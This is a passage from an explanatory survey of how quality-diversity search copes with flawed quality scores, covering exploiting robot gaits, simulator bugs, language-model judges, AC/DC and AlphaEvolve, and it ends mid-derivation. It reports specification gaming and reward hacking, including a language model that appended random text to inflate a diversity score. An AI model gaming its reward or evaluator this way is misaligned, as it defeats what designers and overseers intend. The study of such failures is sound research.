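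Averaging more trials reduces only the errors that vary from trial to trial. If an instruction happens to suit the 16 questions used in the search, running it a thousand times on those questions will still give an inflated score. New questions would expose that error, but not a mistake in the marking scheme. If a simulator adds half a metre to the distance of every robot that bounces, a bouncing robot's average over 10,000 trials will be very precise but still half a metre too high.

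## What happens when the quality score measures the wrong thing?

A systematic error favours the same candidates in every trial, so a search that selects for the score also selects for the error. Suppose a simulator adds two metres to the distance of every robot that bounces. MAP-Elites sorts six-legged robots into cells by how much of the time their feet touch the ground. It finds both a steady gait and a bouncing gait for every cell except the last, which has only a steady gait because the feet never leave the ground.

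| Feet on the ground | Steady gait: real distance | Bouncing gait: real distance | Bouncing gait: recorded distance | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.5 m | bouncing |
| 60% | 2.8 m | 1.0 m | 3.0 m | bouncing |
| 100% | 2.2 m | – | – | steady |

The map's recorded QD-score is 8.7, but its elites actually cover only 4.7 metres in total. The three steady gaits would have covered 8.0 metres, so the faulty map scores higher than a sound one would. Two cells in the faulty map hold an exploit, a way of scoring well without the competence the designer wanted.

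A search for the single best robot would have returned only one exploit, the first bouncing gait, and that robot covers 1.5 metres. The map also contains a steady robot that covers 2.2 metres. A varied archive can therefore contain more exploits and still preserve a robot better than the one that scores highest.

### How an exploit spreads

In MAP-Elites, a mutated copy of a bouncing robot often bounces too. If the copy is assigned to a neighbouring cell, it has a two-metre advantage over any steady gait there. The exploit can therefore spread to every cell whose descriptor values allow bouncing.

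In novelty search with local competition, a bouncing robot among steady ones may beat all 15 of its neighbours and get the maximum score. Its children tend to land near it in the descriptor space and score just as well. Once most robots in the area bounce, each beats only some of its neighbours, but a steady robot there beats hardly any. Steady robots in distant parts of the space are unaffected until bouncing ones arrive.

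Local competition counts how many neighbours a candidate beats, so an exploit that adds a hundred metres scores no higher than one that adds just enough to beat the same neighbours. The size of the error matters more in CMA-MAE, because the search moves towards candidates that beat their cells' thresholds by the most. A huge false score would keep drawing the search towards it until the thresholds rose to match.

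Errors in the quality score do harm when they favour some candidates over others. An error that added two metres to every robot's score would not change the ranking.

### Exploits in simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In some, the designer had defined the score badly. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some somersaulted to travel farther. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

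Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first measured the highest point a creature's centre of gravity reached, which rewarded tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how high the initially lowest block rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. They scored almost ten times higher without jumping.

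In other accounts, the fault was in the simulator. Sims's simulator calculated movement in steps, and its errors accumulated when parts moved fast, so creatures could swim at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. A simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for smaller bodies, so robots with only a few blocks could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out hard enough to make them vibrate along the ground.

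These two kinds of fault need different checks. A real tower also falls over, so it would still score well in a hardware test, but a twitching swimmer would fail in real water. The faults could also affect different parts of a map. If height were an axis, falling could take over only the cells for tall bodies, while twitching could fill the whole map because it might work for bodies of almost any height or mass.

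One exploit changed the scores of other candidates as well. A program-repair system compared each candidate's output with target files, and one candidate deleted those files. The test then gave every candidate a perfect score. MAP-Elites usually replaces the program in a cell only when a new one scores higher, so any cell holding a perfect score would never change again.

Patches often solve the problem. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. But a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms first put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists forbade that, the search violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

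Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain why designers can't count on finding a score without loopholes. They call a substitute score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the designer wants. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a substitute that ranks policies differently from the designer's true score can be unhackable only if one of the two scores is constant.

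Lehman and colleagues chose surprising accounts from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how common exploits are. Most of the accounts also come from searches with a single score. They show that selection readily finds faults in a score, but not whether keeping an archive makes the problem worse.

### Different labels, the same fault

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) provides better evidence that MAP-Elites can fill its cells with exploits. It used a neural network trained to name the objects in photographs. Each kind of object had its own cell, and an image's quality was the network's confidence that the image showed that object. MAP-Elites produced images that the network labelled with high confidence but people could not recognise.

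The network gave the archived images varied labels, but the images did not show the things the labels named. The image encoding did not cause this mismatch, because people had used the same kind of encoding to evolve recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked.

The paper also reports, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time led to the same result. This suggests that MAP-Elites neither caused the problem nor fixed it. But the paper's aim was to test the image network, not to compare search methods under a faulty score.

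A similar system, the Innovation Engine, had better results. Lehman and colleagues report that it also used neural networks to judge images of many kinds, and that people could recognise many of the objects. The researchers submitted a selection to a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. It was among the 35.5% of submissions that the jury accepted and the 21.3% that won an award. A network's judgement can therefore lead to worthwhile images as well as exploits, but the award is weak evidence about the rest of the archive because the researchers chose what to submit.

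A quality score learned from examples may be especially unreliable when a search seeks variety. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) used MAP-Elites to generate games, with a quality score learned partly from 98 games that people had made. Those games fell in only 47 of the map's 2,000 cells, so the other 1,953 represented kinds of game with no human example. The scores there may still have been accurate, but MAP-Elites is designed to search these cells, even if an ordinary optimiser would never reach them.

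A quality score can also produce trivial variety by ignoring part of a candidate. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a language model to solve school maths problems and give varied responses. The quality score checked only the final answer, so the model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which raised its diversity score without lowering its quality score.

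The researchers tried to fix this by giving less credit for diversity when a response was unrelated to the question. The model then added random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur with a score that judged the whole response.

### Can an archive expose a faulty score?

A map lets a designer compare many kinds of candidate, so a result that should be impossible in one cell can reveal a mistake. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose map had a cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers thought nothing could fill that cell, but MAP-Elites found a gait that did. A video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows.

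In another experiment, researchers disabled the gripper of a simulated robot arm and used MAP-Elites to see how many places the arm could still move a box to. They expected the arm only to push the box around. It moved the box to far more places than they expected, because MAP-Elites found a way for the arm to hit the box that forced the gripper open.

In both cases, the archive showed that the researchers were wrong about what was possible. But the elbow-walking robot did the task as defined, rather than exploiting a fault in the score. It showed that a robot can keep its feet off the ground and still use its legs.

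A single winning solution can also expose a fault in the quality score. When Robert Feldt evolved a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier, the search produced almost perfect solutions suspiciously soon. These solutions applied forces so large that the simulator's number for them overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which counted as no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

If the designer can run only one accurate test, the highest-scoring candidate is often the best one to test, since a large false bonus is likely to put an exploit at the top. Testing random elites may miss the exploit. If 1% of a large map's elites use it, ten random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one that does. If 30% use it, the chance is about 97%. The map's main advantage comes after the designer discovers the fault, because the map may already contain alternatives.

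*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses quality-diversity search to find varied situations in which a trained agent fails. This only indirectly supports the idea that diversity helps with testing. The search relies on a correct verdict of success or failure, so it finds faults in the agent, not in the verdict.

### Gaits that fail on real robots

Choosing only the highest-scoring solution in simulation can be misleading, because it may perform much worse on hardware. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot. Over ten runs, the best gait in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds, but only 411 on the real robot. The real distances also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres compared with 55 in simulation.

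Yet many other gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both. A search that kept only the highest simulated score missed them. These gaits are the strongest evidence that sound solutions can exist alongside exploits, but they don't show that MAP-Elites would keep them. A sound gait survives a higher-scoring exploit only if the descriptor puts it in a cell that the exploit can't reach.

A few tests on the robot can steer the search towards gaits that also work in reality. The transferability approach measures how differently the tested gaits behave on the robot and in simulation, and uses the results to predict this difference for untested gaits. It then selects for both performance and a small predicted difference. Cully and Mouret report that this produced a gait for the four-legged robot that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, after 11 real tests and 200,000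 simulated ones.

In their own six-legged robot experiment, Cully and Mouret added this prediction to local competition, so each gait competed with its neighbours on predicted accuracy as well as orientation. The archive also gave priority to accuracy, so a gait with a better orientation could not replace a more accurate one unless its predicted error was small enough. Even so, every run had some gaits with very large real errors, in regions where the prediction model worked badly.

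### Correcting a map after damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used real trials to correct a map after the search had finished. Their six-legged robot had to keep walking after an injury. The simulator had modelled only an undamaged robot, so after an injury many of the map's scores were systematically wrong. For example, a gait that relied on a missing leg would fail every time.

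The descriptor was the share of time that each foot touched the ground, with five possible values per foot, which gave 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites ran 40 million simulated evaluations over about two weeks on a 16-core computer and found about 13,000 gaits.

After an injury, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. It then corrected its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. Ignoring a small allowance for measurement noise, the correction after the first trial is

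new prediction = map's prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

Similarity is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 as descriptors become more different. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for the first gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.04. The difference is −0.28. The table shows the effect on two untested gaits.

| Gait | Similarity to the tested gait | Map's prediction | New prediction |
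|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0.31 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| C | 0.10 | 0.27 m/s | 0.24 m/s |

The robot would now try C, although the original map ranked it below B. One bad trial lowers the predictions for a family of gaits, so the robot doesn't have to test them one by one. The method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops once the robot finds a gait at least 90% as fast as the best remaining prediction.

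Cully and colleagues tested six conditions on the real robot, using eight maps and five trials per map, for 240 runs in total. They compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed one.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median speed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
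| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four damage conditions, the robot typically adapted in 66 seconds, after eight trials. This is good evidence that a varied map can remain useful when many of its scores become wrong, if some of its gaits still work and the robot can test them.

The score could also be wrong in the real trials. When the robot flipped over, its camera system sometimes recorded a false movement of several metres, which could have made flipping over score as the fastest gait. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

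Another test used a robot arm with eight joints and 14 kinds of damage. The quality score for its map rewarded arm positions whose joint angles were similar to one another, which was unrelated to the final task of dropping a ball into a bin. The map was still useful because the descriptor recorded where the gripper ended up, so the robot could look up positions near the bin. A badly chosen quality score may therefore do less harm if the descriptor captures what the user will need.

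The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. For those two, the map didn't contain the solutions that would have worked. Real trials can correct the scores of gaits or positions that the search kept, but they can't add ones that it never found.

### Later uses of real tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor to this approach called reset-free trial and error, which also starts with a MAP-Elites map of an undamaged robot. The method relies on some of the good behaviours still working after damage, which is mainly true of complex robots such as humanoids and robots with many legs.

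*Multi-Task Multi-Behavior MAP-Elites* (2023) searched for ways a faulty humanoid robot could use its hands to avoid falling. Its algorithm solved 20.8% more tasks than random search and found twice as many solutions per solved task as the comparison methods. The experiments were run only in simulation, so they did not test whether the solutions would work on a physical robot.

Real tests can also correct a learned model during a search. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) describes a method that predicts quality with a model that takes little compute to run. MAP-Elites searches every part of the map for designs whose predicted quality is high or uncertain. The program runs the full evaluation on some of these designs and uses the results to improve the model.

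A model can also put designs in the wrong cells. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) used a neural network to predict how card decks would perform in a computer game. When the researchers played the decks in the game, only 3% belonged in the cells where the model had put them, although the average error was just 2.45 cells. In two tasks in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), the average error was about 7 to 11 cells.

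Such a predicted map can still be a good source of candidates for full evaluation, but treating it as the finished collection would be a mistake. In the human-robot study, the re-evaluated scenarios landed in different parts of the real map and quickly raised its QD-score.

### Control and creativity

Open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things without a fixed end point, gives designers even less control over what it produces. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what the designer ideally wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents learn to pursue, all of which can differ. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but humans pursue many other goals and use birth control.

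The score in an ordinary search usually describes the desired product, but in an open-ended search it may only describe conditions that the designer hopes will lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this indirectness makes open-ended searches harder to control. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, who sets incentives but doesn't design each product.

More control may have drawbacks. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast a society where scientists share everything with one where a central agency decides what they study. The first may produce dangerous discoveries, while the second may make little progress. The paper contains no experiments on this trade-off and few firm recommendations.

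One proposed test uses MAP-Elites. The search would receive two lists of cells and have to find high-scoring candidates for one list without ever finding any for the other. This is harder than deleting the unwanted elites afterwards, because the search must avoid evaluating them at all. MAP-Elites normally tries to fill every cell.

Their suggestion for studying the gap between simulation and reality is more immediately practical. Researchers could train agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one, which would be much cheaper than building robots. But the two simulators would need different faults. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about combining several evaluators, since their diversity does not remove an error they share.

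### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment seems to have deliberately corrupted a quality score and then compared quality-diversity search with plain optimisation. Cully and colleagues came close, because damage to their robot made the map's scores wrong. But none of the five alternatives they tested replaced the map with a set of high-scoring gaits found by plain optimisation.

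Research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, offers a model for the missing experiment. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied nine combinations of a task and a faulty reward. More capable agents generally got more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, even though the two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. In four combinations, the true reward dropped sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability. A quality score that looks accurate in ordinary use may therefore still fail under a stronger search.

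*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) built a known gap between the faulty and true rewards into a small simulated world. Because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong, they could measure how well a remedy worked. A similar experiment with walking robots could go as follows:

1. Define the true score as the distance a robot travels, and the faulty score as that distance plus a bonus for bouncing.
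2. Run MAP-Elites, novelty search with local competition and a search for quality alone, with the same number of evaluations and only the faulty score.
3. Restart the search for quality several times, so that it also produces a set of candidates.
4. Choose the same number of candidates from each method and measure their true scores.
5. Repeat everything with larger and smaller bonuses, longer runs, and descriptors that do or do not separate bouncing robots from steady ones.

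The researchers should report how many of each method's candidates exploit the bonus, and the best true score a user could find with, say, ten accurate tests. A method could do worse on the first measure and better on the second, as the map in the bouncing example did. Restarting the quality search matters because ten different candidates give a user more chances than one, even if the search didn't reward diversity.

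Much of the result would probably depend on the descriptor. If it separates bouncing robots from steady ones, MAP-Elites should keep some steady gaits no matter how large the bonus is. If every cell allows bouncing, a large enough bonus could remove all the steady gaits from the map, and the user might do just as well with the restarted search.

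## What happens when a language model judges quality or interest?

Several recent systems use a language model to judge candidates' quality, their difference from one another, or both. These systems search for things like short stories, poems and ideas for new tasks, which can't be checked with a tape measure the way a robot's recorded distance can. People can rate them, but too slowly for a search that produces thousands of candidates.

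### A search that writes, rates and sorts its own texts

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used language models in every step of MAP-Elites that had needed a hand-made measure. One of their tasks was to write varied short stories about a spy and a politician. The program repeats these steps:

1. It puts a few stories from the map into a prompt, and a language model writes another in the same vein.
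2. A second model answers yes or no to a question about whether the story is good and on topic. The probability it gives to "yes" determines the quality score, which can reach 1.
3. The same model answers a question about the kind of story, such as whether it is a romance or a horror story. The probabilities of the two answers determine which of 20 cells the story belongs in.
4. The program applies the usual MAP-Elites rule to decide whether to store the story.

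The probabilities did not change in step with what a reader would notice, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the scale.

Each method ran five times for 2,000 iterations. By the model's own ratings, the search had a significantly higher QD-score than all the simpler methods, including one that prompted the writer with the same three hand-written examples every time. Six people, drawn from the paper's authors and their colleagues, then rated samples from one to five and sorted them by kind without knowing which method had produced them. The human QD-score in the table sums the ratings for each kind of text the raters recognised, rescaled to stay below 1.

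| Method | Human QD-score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same three examples every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The search's clear lead over fixed examples almost disappeared when people rated the texts. This may be partly because the raters saw only five texts from each run and sorted them into three kinds, so their ratings could not capture finer variety. Still, the result shows how much a comparison can depend on who computes the score.

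The model was quite good at sorting texts by kind. It agreed with a human rater 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same kind, the model agreed with them 82% of the time.

### High scores that people did not share

Human ratings generally rose with the model's quality score, but only up to a score of 0.995. This is a problem because selection pushes texts towards the top of the range. MAP-Elites would replace a story rated 0.996 with one rated 0.999, even though that difference is not evidence that the second is better. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts scored highly because they contained phrasings the model favoured.

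The hand-written examples seem to have prevented much worse failures. When the search started from texts that the model had written without examples, the model's QD-scores stayed about as high as before, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23 and the human QD-score halved to 0.383.

The judge's ratings were also misleading when the researchers compared writer models with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest had the lowest QD-score based on the judge's ratings, but human ratings rose with size, from 3.43 to 3.60 to 4.03. These figures come from small samples in one task, so they only suggest that the judge can rank methods in the wrong order.

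A cruder automatic judge did worse. It used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers to score how close each text's meaning was to a written description. The highest-scoring texts ended up almost repeating the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In one comparison where only the judge differed, people rated the resulting opinion pieces 1.7 on average with this judge and 3.2 with a language model.

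The researchers also used the language model's quality rating as a minimal criterion. This significantly raised the QD-score when the search measured difference by how few words two texts shared. Nonsense can easily use new words, so this version of the search had a lot of incompetent variety to remove. When the language model also supplied the descriptor for novelty search, the criterion helped only on the hardest task, which sorted stories by both genre and ending.

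Competent stories can still differ in the wrong way. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would probably care about.

### Which learnable tasks are interesting?

Teaching an agent new skills requires tasks it can learn, but almost all learnable tasks are dull. A robot that has learned to fetch three cups can learn to fetch four, then five. Each task is technically new and might pass a difficulty test like POET's.

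*OMNI* (2023) proposes letting a large model choose which learnable tasks are interesting. The model may have learned what people find worthwhile from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on, without anyone having to write a formula for it. Adding this test of interest to a test of learnability is meant to filter out tasks that are learnable but trivial.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a model write the tasks, as computer code. The model can't process the whole archive at once, so the program gives it only a small batch of related tasks while it writes. The program then finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The paper compares this to a researcher checking the literature before publishing an idea.

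Like a novelty score, this check looks up a candidate's nearest neighbours, but it uses a language model's judgement instead of a distance. The model can classify fetching five cups as nearly the same task as fetching four, even if the two programs look different. However, it receives only the neighbours that the similarity search returns, so if the search misses an earlier task that the new one duplicates in a different form, the model can't compare the two.

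The judge can also narrow the search. Because the model is trained on human writing, it may rate a task that people have rarely written about as pointless, even though the task could be a valuable stepping stone.

### Evolving language models and their tasks together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model judge with two minimal criteria. The system, AC/DC, evolves a population of language models alongside the tasks that test them, much as minimal criterion coevolution evolves solvers alongside mazes. The aim is a group of small models with complementary skills.

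The search starts with three versions of the same base model, usually one trained for general instructions, one for mathematics and one for code. To make a child, the search averages two parents' differences from the base model, using random weights, and adds the result to the base. It may then make small random changes. A large language model writes the tasks, each with a question and a program that scores the answers. In every generation, 16 parent models produce eight children, and the search tests models on 250 tasks. A run lasts 50 generations.

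AC/DC uses a form of dominated novelty search, which compares each model only with better ones. Its descriptor for each model is a list of the tasks that the model solves. A model gets credit for solving tasks that a better model fails, and more credit if most of the population fails them too. In this example, there is only one better model.

| Task | Share of models that fail it | Better model | Candidate |
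|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | solves | solves |
| 2 | 0.3 | solves | fails |
| 3 | 0.7 | solves | fails |
| 4 | 0.9 | fails | solves |

The candidate scores 0.9 out of a possible 2.0, or 45%, all of it from task 4. Failing tasks 2 and 3 in an original way would earn nothing, so this descriptor excludes much incompetent variety. But a lucky guess on task 4 would earn the same 45%.

### The gibberish filter

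Merging can damage a model so badly that it produces only jumbled words, which may still match a task's expected answer by accident. AC/DC therefore has a judge model read each new model's responses to three random tasks, and discards the new model if the judge labels them gibberish. The responses must be reasonably coherent and attempt the task, but they don't have to be correct.

The filter lets through any model that is fluent but wrong. It can also miss a model that produces gibberish only sometimes. If a model does so on one task in five, there is a 51% chance that none of the three sampled responses will be gibberish. The judge's instructions also list a highly unexpected format as a sign of gibberish, so the filter could reject an unusual model that works.

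### The filter against impossible tasks

If no model in the population solves a new task, AC/DC replaces it with the task it came from. This removes questions that have no answer and scoring programs that reject every response. But like the original rule for mazes, it also removes tasks that are only slightly too hard for the current models.

A task can pass even if its official answer is wrong, as long as one model gives the same wrong answer. Multiple-choice questions make this especially easy, and one of the hand-written starting tasks was a law question with four options. If 16 models guessed independently on such a question, there would be a 99% chance that at least one chose the official answer, even if the question made no sense. Related models probably make similar guesses, so the real chance would be lower.

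In AC/DC, the model that writes a task must also try to solve it, and can revise the task if something goes wrong. A judge compares each task with the three most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new. In a run, about a thousand tasks passed all the checks and about as many failed.

Human reviewers found 44 of 45 generated tasks correct, 31 unlike standard test questions and 17 creative. But they were told to assess each task's definition and ignore its implementation, so their ratings are weak evidence that the scoring programs worked. They also disagreed about creativity, with one reviewer finding 21% of the generated tasks creative and another 69%.

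### Did the models learn different things?

Dai and colleagues measured the share of test questions that at least one model in a group answered correctly. They call this Coverage, but "joint accuracy" is clearer here because the measure doesn't involve cells. The table gives the average over eight sets of questions, with eight answers allowed per question in the first three results columns and one in the last.

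| Model family | AC/DC, eight models | General model asked eight times | Three starting models, eight answers in total | Much larger model asked once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.8% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 60.4% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

AC/DC's groups easily beat the much larger models, and the three Qwen groups also beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 68.1%. But a group that gives eight answers has eight chances to be right. When the starting models also got eight answers, they did better than AC/DC in three of the four families, though the starting models' lead with Qwen 3 depended on a single set of coding questions. The paper's objection is that the split of three general, three coding and two mathematical answers was hand-picked. That is true, but using this split takes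 far less computation than 50 generations of evolution.

AC/DC clearly did best with DeepSeek. With Llama 3, a fifth model family, it scored 61.4%, below the 65.5% from asking the general model eight times, apparently because the Llama 3 models merged badly.

The researchers also removed parts of the system, using Qwen 2 and leaving out one set of mathematics questions.

| Version | Joint accuracy, three models | Joint accuracy, eight models |
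|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.8% | 69.0% |
| No gibberish filter | 58.4% | 68.1% |
| No novelty check on tasks | 60.3% | 68.6% |
| Models selected for quality alone | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| No mutation | 59.7% | 67.8% |
| None of these parts | 58.5% | 62.0% |

The gibberish filter mattered more in the group of three, where one bad model takes up a third of the places. The novelty check made the smallest difference in both columns. Rejecting similar tasks may have made the collection more interesting, but it did little to improve the models' abilities. With eight models, removing everything at once lowered the result by seven percentage points, far more than removing any one part, so the parts seem to compensate for each other. The comparison did not include a version without the impossible-task filter, so we can't tell how much that filter contributed.

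New tasks also seemed to help. With Qwen 2.5, joint accuracy in groups of eight was 67.9% after a full run and 64.3% with only the initial tasks. But the lower figure is for a group from the fifth generation of a run, used on the assumption that progress would soon have stopped without new tasks. Some of the difference may therefore come from the full run's 45 extra generations of search.

### Biased judges

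Dai and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are prone to position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, and to verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers. Shuffling the answers can average out position bias. Verbosity bias is harder to correct because it could spread across a map, as the bouncing gaits did, and fill every genre with overlong stories.

In another experiment by Bradley and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them and sorted them by form and tone. Its ratings of the same poem never varied by more than one point out of ten. The ratings were therefore consistent, but the human study did not include the poems, so it could not show whether the ratings were right.

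AC/DC's results give some idea of how often a judge misses a correct answer. In one test, a judge saw the answers of all eight Qwen 2.5 models to each mathematics question and chose one. On a set of harder questions, at least one answer was correct 88.2% of the time, and the chosen answer was correct 77.9% of the time. On a set of school maths problems, the figures were 96.4% and 89.9%. So when at least one answer was correct, the judge chose a wrong one about 12% of the time on the harder set and 7% on the easier one. Nobody can calculate the equivalent rate for creative writing, because it has no answer key.

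### Do errors in quality and difference go together?

A judge that supplies both the quality score and the descriptor may get both wrong for the same candidate. Suppose it overrates 10% of stories and puts 10% in the wrong genre. If the errors are independent, 1% of stories have both, but if the same confusing stories cause both errors, 10% do. Like the four-legged robot misfiled as three-legged, an overrated story in the wrong genre's cell can keep out stories that belong there.

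Bradley and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. When the search started without hand-written examples, people rated the texts much lower, while the judge's scores hardly changed. The judge's agreement with people about the kind of text also fell, from 83% to 60%. But agreement between two people fell too, from 80% to 60%, so some of these texts may have been hard to classify.

In another test, the researchers gave the judge eight worked examples of how to classify stories. The average human rating of the resulting stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but agreement on genre fell from 80% to 57%. Neither result shows how often both errors affected the same story. To find out, researchers would have to compare the judge with people on each text, and then repeat the search with separate judges for quality and genre.

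AC/DC uses one model for even more steps. The model that writes the tasks also tries to solve them as a check, decides whether they are new, and grades answers that need a judge. If it has learned something false, it may write a task based on the error, confirm the wrong answer, and reward models that repeat it.

The paper appears to contain a grading error. One task asked for a proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime between n and 2n when n is greater than 1. The system counted a merged model's proof as a success, but the proof is wrong. It constructs a large number that supposedly must have a prime factor between n and 2n. When n is 2, that number is 47, which is prime and outside the range from 2 to 4. The gibberish filter would not have caught the error, because the proof is fluent and reaches the right conclusion.

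Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models as judges, hoping that their blind spots are unrelated. This would not remove errors that all the judges share, such as accepting proofs that merely look right.

### Programs that a machine can check

Some searches avoid the problem by using language models only to write candidates. AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses Google's Gemini models, evolves computer programs this way. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the system's fitness function and names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed.

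According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores return to the database, where they are used to generate later ones. This is a much stricter test than a judge's opinion. The system can also use MAP-Elites to keep the programs varied, with descriptors such as program length and code complexity. As with the sorting programs, such descriptors can reward padding even when every program is correct.

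The evaluator also determines what can count as a discovery. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that such systems can work only in fields where an evaluator exists, and that their results are only as trustworthy as the evaluator. They suit algorithms and formal proofs but would not suit a new explanation of a historical event.

Even in mathematics, the evaluator restricts the search. In some experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for a mathematical object, and the evaluator scored the best object each program found in a fixed time. A program got no credit for a better object that it would have found with more time.

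Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many of these became clear only after the users saw early results. Until the evaluator includes them, a program can score higher without solving the problem the user had in mind.

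A reliable evaluator can still accept any amount of trivial variety. A proof checker can confirm that 4,812 + 377 = 5,189, and then a million other sums. Each proof would be correct and different, but a person or a model would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving.

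## Does a threshold remove misspecification or move it?

A threshold partly removes misspecification, the gap between what a test measures and what its designer wanted, and partly moves it. Many errors in a quality score become harmless, but searching for novelty among the candidates that pass is more likely to exploit the errors that remain, which then appear as false passes.

### Why a threshold should help

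A threshold is easier to specify than a full objective. A pass-or-fail test only has to classify each of 1,000 candidates correctly, while a quality score has to put all 499,500 pairs of them in the right order.

A threshold also gives no reward for exceeding it. In the earlier example, a faulty simulator recorded 3.5 metres for a bouncing robot that really covered 1.5, so MAP-Elites kept it instead of a steady robot that covered 3. With a minimal criterion of one metre, both pass and neither has an advantage. The error then matters only for a robot that passes by bouncing on the spot.

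This tolerance disappears as the threshold rises. At 3.2 metres, the steady robot fails and the bouncing one passes. *Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough, can also turn into optimising when the threshold is high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) sets its threshold midway between the best option and the second best, so only the best can pass.

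There is reason to avoid optimising a score that might be wrong. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, argue that an AI maximising risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even if few of the available strategies are unethical, unless its objective sufficiently accounts for the risk of picking one.

But a threshold relieves the pressure more for some than for others. A reader of *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 blog post by Ryan Carey, gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If pay stops rising above a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning don't need to teach to the test, but bad teachers still do because it is their best chance of passing. A search has the same problem wherever real competence is impossible, because any candidate that passes there is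 a false positive.

### How much harm can get through?

Suppose a program draws candidates at random from a base distribution, such as all the controllers that a random generator can produce, and a share q of them passes. Let D(x) be the probability of drawing candidate x, and let h(x) be any harm the designer cares about, as long as it is never negative. The average harm among the candidates that pass is then

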